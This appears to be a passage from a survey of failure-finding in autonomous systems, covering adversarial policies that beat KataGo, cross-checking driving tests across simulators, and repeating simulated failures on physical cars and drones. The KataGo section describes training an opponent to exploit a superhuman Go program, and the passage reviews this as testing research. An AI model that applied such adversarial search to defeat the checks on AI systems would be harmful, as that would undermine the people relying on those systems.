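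Invalid questions are probably more common among the failures than these percentages suggest, because an agent is unlikely to find the right answer when a necessary clue is missing. The rule that makes context less explicit had the highest failure rate of the nine rules, at 66%, but some of those failures may come from questions that nobody could answer. Lost clues were the most common problem in the invalid questions that Li and colleagues examined, and in one example this rule had removed the year and score that identified a song contest result.

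Chance may account for other failures, since each changed question was run only once. An agent that answers a question correctly nine times in ten has a 73% chance of passing all three preliminary runs, and it would still fail one later run in ten on the unchanged question. Rerunning the unchanged questions would show how many failures to expect by chance.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

The rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won, so there is little doubt about whether the inputs are valid or the oracle is correct. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for failures in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations, and it gets stronger with more search, measured in visits per move. At 4,096 visits, it was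 much stronger than the best human players.

The test case here is a whole strategy. Wang and colleagues trained a second program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned whatever beat that opponent. They had grey-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position, which let their program predict KataGo's replies, but they did not use the network's weights. The training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

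An early version of the opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, a trick that depends on the scoring rules used for computer Go. After the researchers blocked this trick and trained again, the new opponent won by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo's search used 4,096 visits per move and 72% of 50 games when it used 10 million, although the opponent loses to human amateurs.

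The failure also occurred outside the experiment. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy by studying the recorded games. Playing on a public server without a computer's help, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team did not run. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. Other people used the strategy to beat KataGo and four other strong programs: ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The program trained to beat KataGo did poorly against other programs without further training, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It had evidently adapted to KataGo's particular replies and had not learned the general weakness that the people understood.

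Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness. The failure was therefore extremely rare in ordinary play. Once people knew about the weakness, a skilled player could exploit it in most games, so the failure rate depended almost entirely on the opponent.

### Repairing the failures without repairing the fault

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings as the starting point for a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. After further training against the repaired program, the opponent won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring.

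In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks and two other defences. One was nine rounds of training in which an opponent looked for a way to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to stop it. The other was a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness. The researchers trained new opponents against each defence.

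| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by the new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four opponents won by capturing rings, which differed in size, position or the stones inside them. People can easily handle these variations, but the networks had not learned to generalize across them. Another opponent found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network, which needlessly gave away two stones. This opponent won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

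The defences did make attacks harder. A separate opponent trained against the final network from the nine rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed opponent took far less computing power than finding a new attack. They think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Their results cover networks up to May 2024.

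The repairs to the Go program removed the known failures but left much of the fault, which only a new search against the repaired program revealed. Replaying the old games would have made the problem look solved. Developers run the same risk if they retrain a navigation assistant on the requests that failed in one search and then test it only on those requests.

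## Repeating the tests in a second simulator

When a simulated car leaves the road, the fault may lie in the driving software or in the simulator. Repeating the test in a simulator built by other people can help show which, because a flaw in one simulator is often absent from another. Robotics researchers have used this check for years. Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018), in *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, mention a team that evolved behaviours for a humanoid robot in one simulator and ran the successful ones in a second, to remove those that exploited unrealistic physics. The remaining behaviours worked better on the real robot, after a person had corrected an instability.

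A tester can rerun individual failed tests in the second simulator to see whether each one fails again, or repeat the whole search there to see whether it leads to the same conclusions about the system.

### A pedestrian warning system in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues did both in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) with PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians but does not brake. They used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In the test scene, a car drives along a straight road while a pedestrian crosses from the right. Five numbers define a test: the car's speed, the two coordinates of the pedestrian's starting point, and the pedestrian's direction and speed.

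The genetic algorithm NSGA-II tried to minimise three scores:

- the distance between the car and the pedestrian
- the distance between the pedestrian and the warning area, a rectangle in front of the car
- the time to collision, which is the time until impact if both keep their current velocities.

A scenario was critical if the pedestrian came within 1 m of the car or within 0.5 seconds of a collision. A critical scenario was also a violation if PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues ran 40 searches of 150 minutes in each simulator, and each search returned ten scenarios.

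All 800 scenarios were critical, and the two simulators produced almost the same number of violations, 229 in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. But decision trees linked most PreScan violations to car speeds above 68 km/h, and most Pro-SiVIC violations to the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only shared finding was that every scenario with a car speed of at least 72 km/h was a violation.

Borg and colleagues then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other one.

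| | From PreScan to Pro-SiVIC | From Pro-SiVIC to PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| Violations re-run | 229 | 236 |
| Still a violation | 78 (34%) | 212 (90%) |
| Still critical, but PeVi detected the pedestrian | 45 | 0 |
| No longer critical | 106 | 24 |

The share of confirmed failures therefore depends heavily on which simulator the search used. After any search, some failures will probably not recur in the second simulator, because the search picks scenarios in which the pedestrian only just meets the car, and a small difference in how either moves can turn a collision into a miss. Across all 400 scenarios, about 31% stopped being critical in each direction.

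The differences in detection are harder to explain, since they occurred in only one direction. In 38 re-runs, PeVi missed the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC after detecting one in PreScan. Borg and colleagues suggest the simulators' sensor models, the pedestrian's movement or PeVi itself as possible causes. The scenes also differed slightly. PreScan's pedestrian was a man who swung his arms as he ran, while Pro-SiVIC's was a woman who pumped her arms like a sprinter.

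Time to collision, which comes from the sensor model, varied most between simulators. It differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49% of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios re-run in PreScan. The distance to the warning area differed by at most 1 m in 87% of them. Borg and colleagues therefore recommend scores that depend as little as possible on a simulator's internal models.

### Digital siblings

Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, combined the results of two simulators, which they call digital siblings. They tested networks that steer a car from camera images and have to keep it in its lane. Each test is a road, and the method has four steps:

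1. Run DeepHyperion's MAP-Elites search separately in the simulators BeamNG and Udacity, sorting the roads into cells by their number of bends and their sharpest curve.
2. Run the roads from each search in the other simulator as well.
3. For each cell, calculate the share of roads on which the car left its lane in each simulator.
4. Multiply the two shares.

If the car fails on 80% of a cell's roads in BeamNG and 50% in Udacity, the combined score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A cell with no failures in one of the simulators scores zero.

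Multiplying the shares measures whether the simulators agree about a cell as a whole, but not whether they agree about each road in it. Suppose a cell contains two roads, and the car fails on one only in BeamNG and on the other only in Udacity. The score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although the simulators disagree about both roads. The score would also be 0.25 if the car failed on the same road in both simulators and passed on the other. Since both simulators run every road, a tester could count the shared failures directly.

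To check the predictions, Biagiola and colleagues ran all the roads in a third simulator, a digital twin built to reproduce a particular 1:16-scale electric car. They trained each of three network designs twice, once on simulator images and once on simulator images altered to look like photographs. The table shows how well each method ranked the cells where the digital twin failed, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve.

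| Network and training images | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulator | 0.654 | 0.512 | 0.684 |
| Chauffeur, simulator | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.742 |
| Epoch, simulator | 0.599 | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| Dave-2, photo-like | 0.403 | 0.306 | 0.398 |
| Chauffeur, photo-like | 0.481 | 0.300 | 0.496 |
| Epoch, photo-like | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.641 |

The combination was best in four of the six cases, but its average score of 0.60 was only slightly higher than BeamNG's 0.58, while Udacity's was 0.50. Using both simulators therefore mainly protects a tester from relying on Udacity alone. This is useful because a tester without a digital twin wouldn't know which simulator was better. However, running both simulators doubles the number of runs, to about 20,500 for the 10,260 roads the searches generated.

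### Searching for shared failures

Digital siblings compare the simulators only after both searches have finished, so a search can spend hours refining failures that exist in only one of them. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, presented MultiSim, which runs every road in two simulators during the search. It records the car's largest deviation from the centre of the lane in each, and breeds from roads that do well on four goals:

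- a large deviation in the first simulator
- a large deviation in the second
- a small difference between the two deviations
- a large distance from the roads already in the archive.

At the end, MultiSim reports the roads on which the car strayed more than 2.2 m in both simulators. Sorokin and colleagues sorted these roads into cells by bends and curvature, took three from each cell, and ran each road five times in a third simulator. They called a failure valid only if the car failed all five times.

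The MultiSim experiments used BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, which had served as the digital twin, and tested three lane-keeping systems: DAVE-2, a vision transformer, and TCP, which also uses a planned route. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator. The comparison with single-simulator searches isn't quite fair, because their failures had to recur five times out of five in both of the other simulators. MultiSim's failures had to recur five times out of five in only the one remaining simulator, after occurring once in each of the two used for the search.

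The results also varied widely around the average. When MultiSim searched in BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the DAVE-2 failures were valid in Udacity, but only about 25% of the TCP failures were. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, with 80% of failures valid. A tester has no obvious way to know in advance which pair will work best.

Even the 99% may be due as much to Udacity as to DAVE-2. Sorokin and colleagues observed that Udacity's car steers less sharply than the cars in the other two simulators, which could explain the many failures that occurred only in Udacity. If the car struggles on most bends in one simulator, nearly any failure found on a bend elsewhere will recur there. Testing DAVE-2 in Udacity on roads it had passed in BeamNG and Donkey would show how often it fails on those too.

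Each MultiSim test takes two runs, so a fixed time budget covers fewer roads. With DAVE-2, MultiSim used 35–56% of its six hours before finding its first valid failure, while searches in one simulator used 22–26%. With TCP, MultiSim was faster, using 31–41% of the budget while searches in one simulator used 59–80%. For DAVE-2, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair of simulators, but also many more invalid ones.

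To save runs, Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict disagreements from the shape of the road, and skipped roads where the predicted probability was above 70%. With BeamNG and Donkey, this raised the number of valid failures per search from 4.1 to 8.3 for TCP but made little difference for the other two systems. The comparison doesn't include the runs from the ten earlier searches per system used to train the classifier. In their example, the predicted disagreements lay between the passing and failing regions of the map. The filter therefore tends to remove borderline roads, where a real car might also fail some of the time.

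### Cheap and costly simulators

Two simulators can also differ in how much detail they model. A fast, low-fidelity simulator might give the driving software every pedestrian's exact position and move the car by a simple formula, while a slower, high-fidelity one generates realistic sensor data and models the car's physics. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) uses failures from a low-fidelity simulator as starting points for a search in a high-fidelity one. Some of these failures occur only in the low-fidelity simulator, but the method can reject those with little computation.

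SimFusion, which Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) presented in *SimFusion*, decides separately for each scenario which simulator to use:

1. Run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and record whether the verdicts agree.
2. Train a classifier to predict agreement from the scenario's settings.
3. Start a genetic search. If the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, run the scenario in the cheap simulator, and otherwise in the costly one.
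4. Re-run the reported failures in the costly simulator.

The two systems tested also run on research vehicles. Autoware Mini had to brake for a pedestrian and react to a car cutting in, and FrenetiX had to change lanes on a motorway. The table shows the average number of confirmed failures per search. The surrogate method replaces some compute-heavy simulator runs with a model's prediction of the fitness score.

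| Scenario | Cheap only | Costly only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

During its searches, SimFusion made 3,085 runs in the slower simulator, 31% fewer than the 4,500 made by searches that used only that simulator. Collecting SimFusion's training data took another 7.4 hours for Autoware. Including that time, spread over six searches, raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still below the surrogate's 99 seconds.

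Most of SimFusion's gain appears to come from using two simulators, although Sorokin and colleagues attribute it to the learned classifier. SimFusion found only 17% more failures with Autoware, and 22% more with FrenetiX, than a version that chose the simulator at random. By these figures, random mixing alone would provide roughly 70% of SimFusion's gain over testing only in the more compute-intensive simulator.

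The classifier may add little because the faster simulator's verdicts contain little information. The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other, but mostly because the system passed in both. The paper's precision and recall figures imply the following results per 1,000 scenarios.

| Agreement | Both pass | Both fail | Only the cheap one fails | Only the costly one fails |
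|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78.5% | 768 | 17 | 165 | 50 |
| 62.3% | 605 | 17 | 244 | 134 |

If the two simulators failed the same number of scenarios but their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on about 77.5% and 66.7% of scenarios, so the observed agreement is no better than chance. The paper is inconsistent about which system belongs to which row and which kind of disagreement was more common, but correcting either point would not change this comparison.

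Testing only in the simulator that needs less computation also misses failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed there and re-ran them in the more computationally demanding simulator, where 20% failed in emergency braking and 16% in the lane change.

### How much agreement proves

Reproducing a failure in a second simulator is evidence that the failure is real only if that simulator reproduces a larger share of real failures than of artefacts, which are failures caused by a flaw in the simulator. Suppose a search finds 50 real failures and 50 artefacts. If the second simulator reproduces 80% of the real failures and 20% of the artefacts, that gives 40 real failures and 10 artefacts, so 80% of the reproduced failures are real. If half of the artefacts come from a simplification that both simulators share, the second simulator reproduces all 25 of those and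 20% of the other 25, which is 5. Only 40 of the 70 reproduced failures (57%) are then real.

Simulators written by different teams can share simplifications. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared three physics simulators with 550 recordings of a plastic cube thrown onto a table. The simulators calculate contact forces in different ways, and Acosta and colleagues tuned each one to match the recordings, but all three still generally failed to reproduce the cube's bounce. They would therefore tend to make the same error in cases where a real object bounces.

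The simulators in the driving studies are less independent than their number suggests. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, while BeamNG models how it deforms. The researchers also matched the scenes, so all three simulators showed the same kind of road, with the same markings on flat green ground. Borg and colleagues removed buildings and shadows to make their two scenes comparable, so their tests could not reveal differences between the simulators in how a pedestrian in the shade is handled.

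Such omissions matter most for systems that rely on cameras. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), which draws on interviews at several companies, practitioners explain that a simulator can be adequate for testing how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing what it perceives. They say lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to reproduce. Two simulators with good physics and poor lighting could agree on every test and still miss failures that low sun would cause.

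Requiring both simulators to agree can also discard real failures. According to Borg and colleagues, PreScan concentrates on physics and mechanics, and Pro-SiVIC on sensors. If a failure depends on a sensor effect that only Pro-SiVIC models, PreScan will not reproduce it, and the disagreement is a reason to trust Pro-SiVIC. The problem is worse when one simulator is much cruder. In the SimFusion data, keeping only the failures found in both simulators would discard at least three-quarters of those found in the more detailed one.

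A tester can avoid this loss by examining the failures that appear in both simulators first and keeping the rest on a separate list. None of the driving studies here checked individual failures on a physical car, so they cannot show how many of the failures found in only one simulator were real. A team with ten runs available on a real vehicle would learn more by reserving a few for tests on which its simulators disagree, because each of those runs also shows which simulator was right about that situation.

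## Repeating the tests on physical vehicles

A test on a physical vehicle can show whether a simulated failure is real. The reality gap is the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding run in the physical world. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) divides it into two parts. The perception gap covers errors in the simulated sensors, such as camera images that lack the noise of a real camera. The actuation gap covers errors in how the simulated vehicle moves, such as turning more tightly than the real one after the same steering command. Either gap can change what the driving software does and whether it passes a test.

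Simulated tests can be wrong in two ways, which Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call false alarms and false confidence in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not occur in the real system, and it wastes engineers' time. False confidence arises when the simulator fails to expose a real failure, which can put a dangerous vehicle on the road.

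### A small car and its simulator

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale electric car, with a simulator of it. Biagiola and colleagues later used this simulator in place of a real car to check their digital siblings, so its accuracy matters for their results too.

The track was an 11-metre loop, 52 cm wide, without traffic or obstacles. The car steered from camera images at up to 5 km/h and only had to stay on the track. Stocco and colleagues used three network designs: DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. They trained one network of each design on 30 hand-driven laps in the simulator and another on 30 laps of the physical track. All six networks then drove 50 laps without a failure.

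To provoke failures, the researchers altered the camera images while the car was driving. They applied 19 standard corruptions, such as blur and artificial fog, at five strengths each, for a total of 285 tests across the three designs. Another 36 tests added an adversarial pattern calculated to push the steering to one side. Testing with the corruptions is a black-box method, but calculating the pattern requires access to the network. Each test was one lap in each setting, and the table counts every lap on which the car left the track, even if it recovered.

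| Change to the images | Tests | Failed in simulation | Failed on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Fog, frost, snow or rain | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Contrast, brightness or saturation | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| Adversarial pattern | 36 | 32 | 22 |

For the corruptions, the totals were similar, with 197 failures in simulation and 206 on the real car. But the real car's failures were more serious. It left the track without recovering in 191 tests, compared with 152 in simulation.

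Totals can be similar even when the results of individual tests differ. Stocco and colleagues gave each run a severity score based on whether the car recovered and how early on the lap it left the track. The real and simulated cars had matching scores in 58% of the corruption tests, including those that both cars passed. The real car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%.

Simulation and the real car agree more when tests are scored only as pass or fail. Of the 86 tests that passed in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the real car. The paper's other counts imply that only about 20 of the roughly 200 tests that failed in simulation passed on the real car. The results therefore matched in about 84% of the corruption tests, compared with about 59% if they had been unrelated. Some of this agreement was to be expected, because strong corruptions can make any camera image useless. With added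 noise, for example, Epoch failed 18 of 20 tests both in simulation and on the real car.

The adversarial pattern produced more false alarms. The real car passed 10 of the 32 tests that the simulated car failed, and never did worse than it. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images weakens the attack, and conclude that testers can reliably run such tests in simulation alone. That would be reasonable for a tester who accepts false alarms, but the experiment used only one kind of attack, and the simulated car passed only four tests.

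Three features of the study make it hard to attribute the disagreements to the simulator:

- The simulated and physical cars used different networks. Two networks of the same design can have different weaknesses after training on different images, even if the simulator is perfect.
- The researchers ran each test once per setting, so some disagreements may be due to chance.
- Software added the fog and rain to the images, so the experiment does not show how the car would behave in real fog.

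### Choosing which passes to repeat

Stocco and colleagues also tried to find the 25 misleading passes without repeating all 86 tests on the real car. During the simulated laps, they ran the network many times on each image with some of its units randomly switched off, and measured how much the steering angle varied. A large variation suggests that the network is uncertain. Repeating only the 42 tests with above-median uncertainty would have found 21 of the 25 misleading passes, compared with about 12 if the 42 tests had been picked at random.

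This is a useful gain, although the method needs more than black-box access because it changes how the network runs. The paper estimates that skipping the other 44 tests saves almost 13 hours, but at its figure of five minutes per test, the saving is under four hours.

### Four ways to run the same test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco also used a Donkey Car, but they tested the same two driving systems in every setting. In the end-to-end system, a single DAVE-2 network turned camera images directly into driving commands. The modular system located obstacles with a depth sensor, planned a path around them, and followed it with a separate controller. Only the end-to-end system was learned, and its training images all came from the real car.

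The researchers ran each driver in four settings:

- **Simulation.** The simulator provided both the sensor data and the car's movement.
- **Vehicle-in-the-loop.** The physical car moved around an empty track while cameras in the room tracked its position. The simulator used this position to generate the images or depth readings that the driver received.
- **Mixed reality.** The physical car used its own sensors, and software inserted simulated obstacles into their data.
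- **Physical driving.** The car, sensors and obstacles were all real.

The easier course had two obstacles on straight sections, where the car had time to react. The harder one had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A third course, in a larger room with a different floor and background, tested the drivers in unfamiliar surroundings. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

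| Driver and course | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Physical driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easier | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, harder | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easier | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
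| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the harder course, simulation gave a false alarm for the end-to-end driver and false confidence for the modular one. A developer relying on simulation would have tried to repair the driver that worked and approved the one that crashed. In the unfamiliar room, simulation gave false confidence for the end-to-end driver too, so developers can't correct for the simulator's errors by assuming that it always overstates or always understates a particular driver's failures.

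Mixed reality matched the physical failure count every time. On the harder course, it also reproduced the end-to-end driver's path with a maximum deviation of about 0.30 m, compared with 3.25 m in simulation. Deviation here is the Fréchet distance, which compares two paths while respecting the order of their points. For the modular driver, mixed reality deviated by 0.84 m and simulation by 1.37 m, so mixed reality matched the physical path less closely there, even though the failure counts were equal.

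### Tracing the failures to perception

The simulated images probably caused the end-to-end driver's false alarm. The driver still failed every run on the harder course when the real car was moving but the images came from the simulator. It passed every run when the images were mostly real. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, simulated images with obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The network had learned only from real images, so the simulation partly tested how it handled unfamiliar graphics.

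Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco also tested the modular driver with its perception module bypassed, giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The physical car, which had previously failed four runs on the harder course, now completed all eight, as did the simulated car. The deviation between the simulated and physical paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The researchers conclude that perception caused the failures and that the simulator had hidden them by supplying ideal sensor data.

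The experiment shows that the car could move well enough to complete the course when given the obstacles' positions, but the car's movement may still have contributed to the failures. In the vehicle-in-the-loop setting, the driver failed two of eight runs even with clean simulated depth readings. Late detection of an obstacle may matter more when the car's steering also differs from what the controller was built for.

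Given the same commands, the simulated car's turning radius was 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m for left turns, but only 0.16 m smaller than the real car's 1.14 m for right turns. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco suspect that whoever calibrated the simulator used right turns. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing had almost no steering error, as expected, because the real car does the driving.

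### How far the small numbers go

The end-to-end result on the harder course is fairly secure despite the small number of runs. If the failure rate were the same in simulation and physical driving, a split as complete as five failures against none would occur by chance only about once in 126 times. For the modular driver, a split at least as uneven as no failures against four would occur about once in 13 times.

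The equal counts in mixed reality and physical driving are only weak evidence that the two have the same failure rate. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 16% to 84%. Even if mixed reality reproduced physical driving perfectly and the true rate were 50%, two sets of eight runs would produce the same count only about one time in five. The data also cannot establish that mixed reality is better than vehicle-in-the-loop testing for the modular driver, since two and four failures out of eight could easily come from the same failure rate.

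The researchers also designed the courses by hand. The share of false alarms could be higher among failures found by search, since a search also keeps layouts where the car fails only because of a simulator error. The study tested only two layouts on one track and one in another room, too few to estimate a general rate of false alarms.

Mixed reality also takes more effort than simulation, because each run happens in real time and needs a physical car, a track and an accurate tracking system. It makes sense to use mixed reality after a simulated search, to check selected failures without putting real obstacles in the car's path.

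### Drones that ignored their pilots

In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) generated tests in simulation and then repeated some of the failures on a physical drone. Their tool, SaFUZZ, tests how a drone switches between modes, for example when a pilot takes over during an automatic flight. It varies the flight stage, the command, its timing and conditions such as wind. Experts specify the possible combinations, and the tool draws tests from them at random, without a fitness function.

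The system under test was Drone Response, software for search-and-rescue drones. Like the modular driver, it follows rules written by programmers, so the results do not directly show how failures of learned agents carry over to physical vehicles. SaFUZZ ran 11,160 simulated tests, 77 of which failed. Chambers and colleagues grouped similar cases and investigated further, which left 11 distinct failures. Three were mistakes in the oracle. One of the remaining eight was too dangerous to repeat outdoors, and another depended on GPS conditions that the team could not control. They tested the other six on a six-rotor drone.

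| Failure in simulation | Result on the physical drone |
|---|---|
| Ignored a command to land while hovering | Started to land, then flew to the next waypoint |
| Ignored the pilot's attempt to take control during take-off | Failed in the same way |
| Switched rapidly between landing and automatic flight | Failed in the same way, and the pilot had to prevent a crash |
| Ignored a command to return during take-off | Failed in the same way |
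| Ignored the pilot while returning after crossing a boundary | Obeyed the pilot |
| Ignored the pilot after a boundary warning | Obeyed the pilot immediately |

Both false alarms involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that limits where the drone may fly. Chambers and colleagues attribute them to the simulator's inaccurate version of it. The other four failures came from how the software handled commands, and the team used the same versions of that software in simulation and outdoors. This may explain why those failures also occurred outdoors, whereas the modular driver's failures depended on sensor data that the simulator had idealised.

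The confirmed failures were also hard to find by ordinary testing. Over 18 months, the development team had found only one of the failures that SaFUZZ exposed, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

Repeating simulated failures on a physical vehicle can reveal false alarms, but not failures that the simulator misses. To find those, a tester also has to repeat tests that the system passed in simulation. *HIFuzz* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a bug that disrupted about one in seven real take-offs but never appeared in the simulator, so no search of the simulator could have found it, however good its fitness function. A few real flights might miss it too, since ten take-offs in a row would all succeed about one time in five.

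### From a model car to a full-size one

A small car has real sensors and motors, but tests on it leave out much of what a full-size car has to deal with. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco give suspension and weight distribution as examples. The tests also took place indoors, without traffic or changing weather.

Speed does not scale simply either. At 5 km/h, a 1:16 car covers as many of its own lengths per second as a full-size car at 80 km/h. If both brake equally hard, the full-size car needs 16 times as many car lengths to stop, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. A manoeuvre that works on the small track may therefore be impossible on a full-size road of the same shape.

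In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested a full-size self-driving car. They built a detailed simulation of a Californian test track from camera images and laser scans. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. Three numbers define each test: when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they hesitate.

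Fremont and colleagues sampled these numbers at random, simulated each test and scored how clearly the car met or violated the safety requirement. They then chose a few representative tests to repeat on the track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. Two of these tests had been unsafe in simulation. In eight track runs of those two tests, the real car behaved unsafely in five and hit the dummy in one. In track runs of the tests that had been safe in simulation, it behaved safely 93.3% of the time.

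Unsafe behaviour was therefore about nine times as common in the tests that had failed in simulation, which is good evidence that the simulator was informative for this scenario. But the failure did not recur in three of the eight runs, so a single safe run on the track would not have shown that a simulated failure was a false alarm. The eight runs also came from only two tests of one kind of crossing, so they do not show how well the simulator predicts failures at higher speeds, in traffic or in bad weather.

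### How often researchers compare verdicts

Such direct comparisons are uncommon. For their 2026 review, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues screened 4,195 publications and analysed 235 that measure or try to reduce the reality gap in testing driving systems. Of these, 132 compare simulation with reality in some direct or matched way. However, the 235 studies most often measure features of sensor data and driving behaviour, such as image similarity or speed. Only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 report a pass/fail rate or how often the automated system had to hand over control.

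The review does not count the studies that compare simulated and physical verdicts test by test. The number is probably well below 34, since a study can report collisions without repeating the same tests in both settings. The review covers only peer-reviewed work in English from 2018 onwards, so manufacturers may have made many more comparisons without publishing them.

More realistic images do not necessarily make test verdicts more accurate. A simulator's images can improve without changing how the car drives, and a small timing error can turn a near miss into a collision. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues found 61 studies that combine at least two kinds of measurement, such as those of sensor data and driving behaviour, but caution that these studies did not necessarily trace an error in one to its effect on the other.

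The literature also does not establish how far results from small vehicles apply to full-size ones. Of the 235 studies, 76 used full-size vehicles and 9 used small vehicles or robots, but only one examined whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues call for benchmarks that run the same tests in simulation and on physical vehicles and publish all four combinations of passing and failing in the two settings. They also want separate results for routine situations and for those close to the pass/fail limit, where small differences are most likely to change the outcome. This would be particularly useful for search-based testing, which produces many tests near that limit.

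## Estimating how often the found failures would occur in use

A failure that also happens on a physical vehicle is real, but it may be too rare to matter. The share of failed tests doesn't show how rare it is, because that share depends on how the tester chose the tests. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulated scene where another vehicle merges into the truck's lane. Each test added errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. With random errors, none of 2,000 runs ended in a collision. When a search method called adaptive stress testing chose the errors, the truck crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs. When the errors came from a generative network trained on the most dangerous errors found so far, the truck crashed in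 3.1% of runs.

The software was the same each time. Only the random runs give a direct estimate of the collision rate, which is below about 0.15% of such merges with 95% confidence. The rate should be even lower with real sensors, because Warner and colleagues deliberately used a pessimistic model of sensor errors.

### The operational profile

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define a program's operational profile as its inputs together with their relative frequencies in use. If testers pick tests in proportion to these frequencies, the failure rate they measure should match the rate that users later see, as long as nobody changes the software. Let O(x) be 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 if it passes, and let p(x) be the share of x in use. The probability of failure is then

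Σ O(x) p(x)

with the sum running over all inputs. It depends on the user as well as the system. Two car parks could run the same parking agent and see very different failure rates if cars usually start facing the goal spot in one and facing away from it in the other. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, makes the same argument about language models.

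The number of faults is no better a guide to how often a system will fail in use than the share of failed tests. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Repairing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

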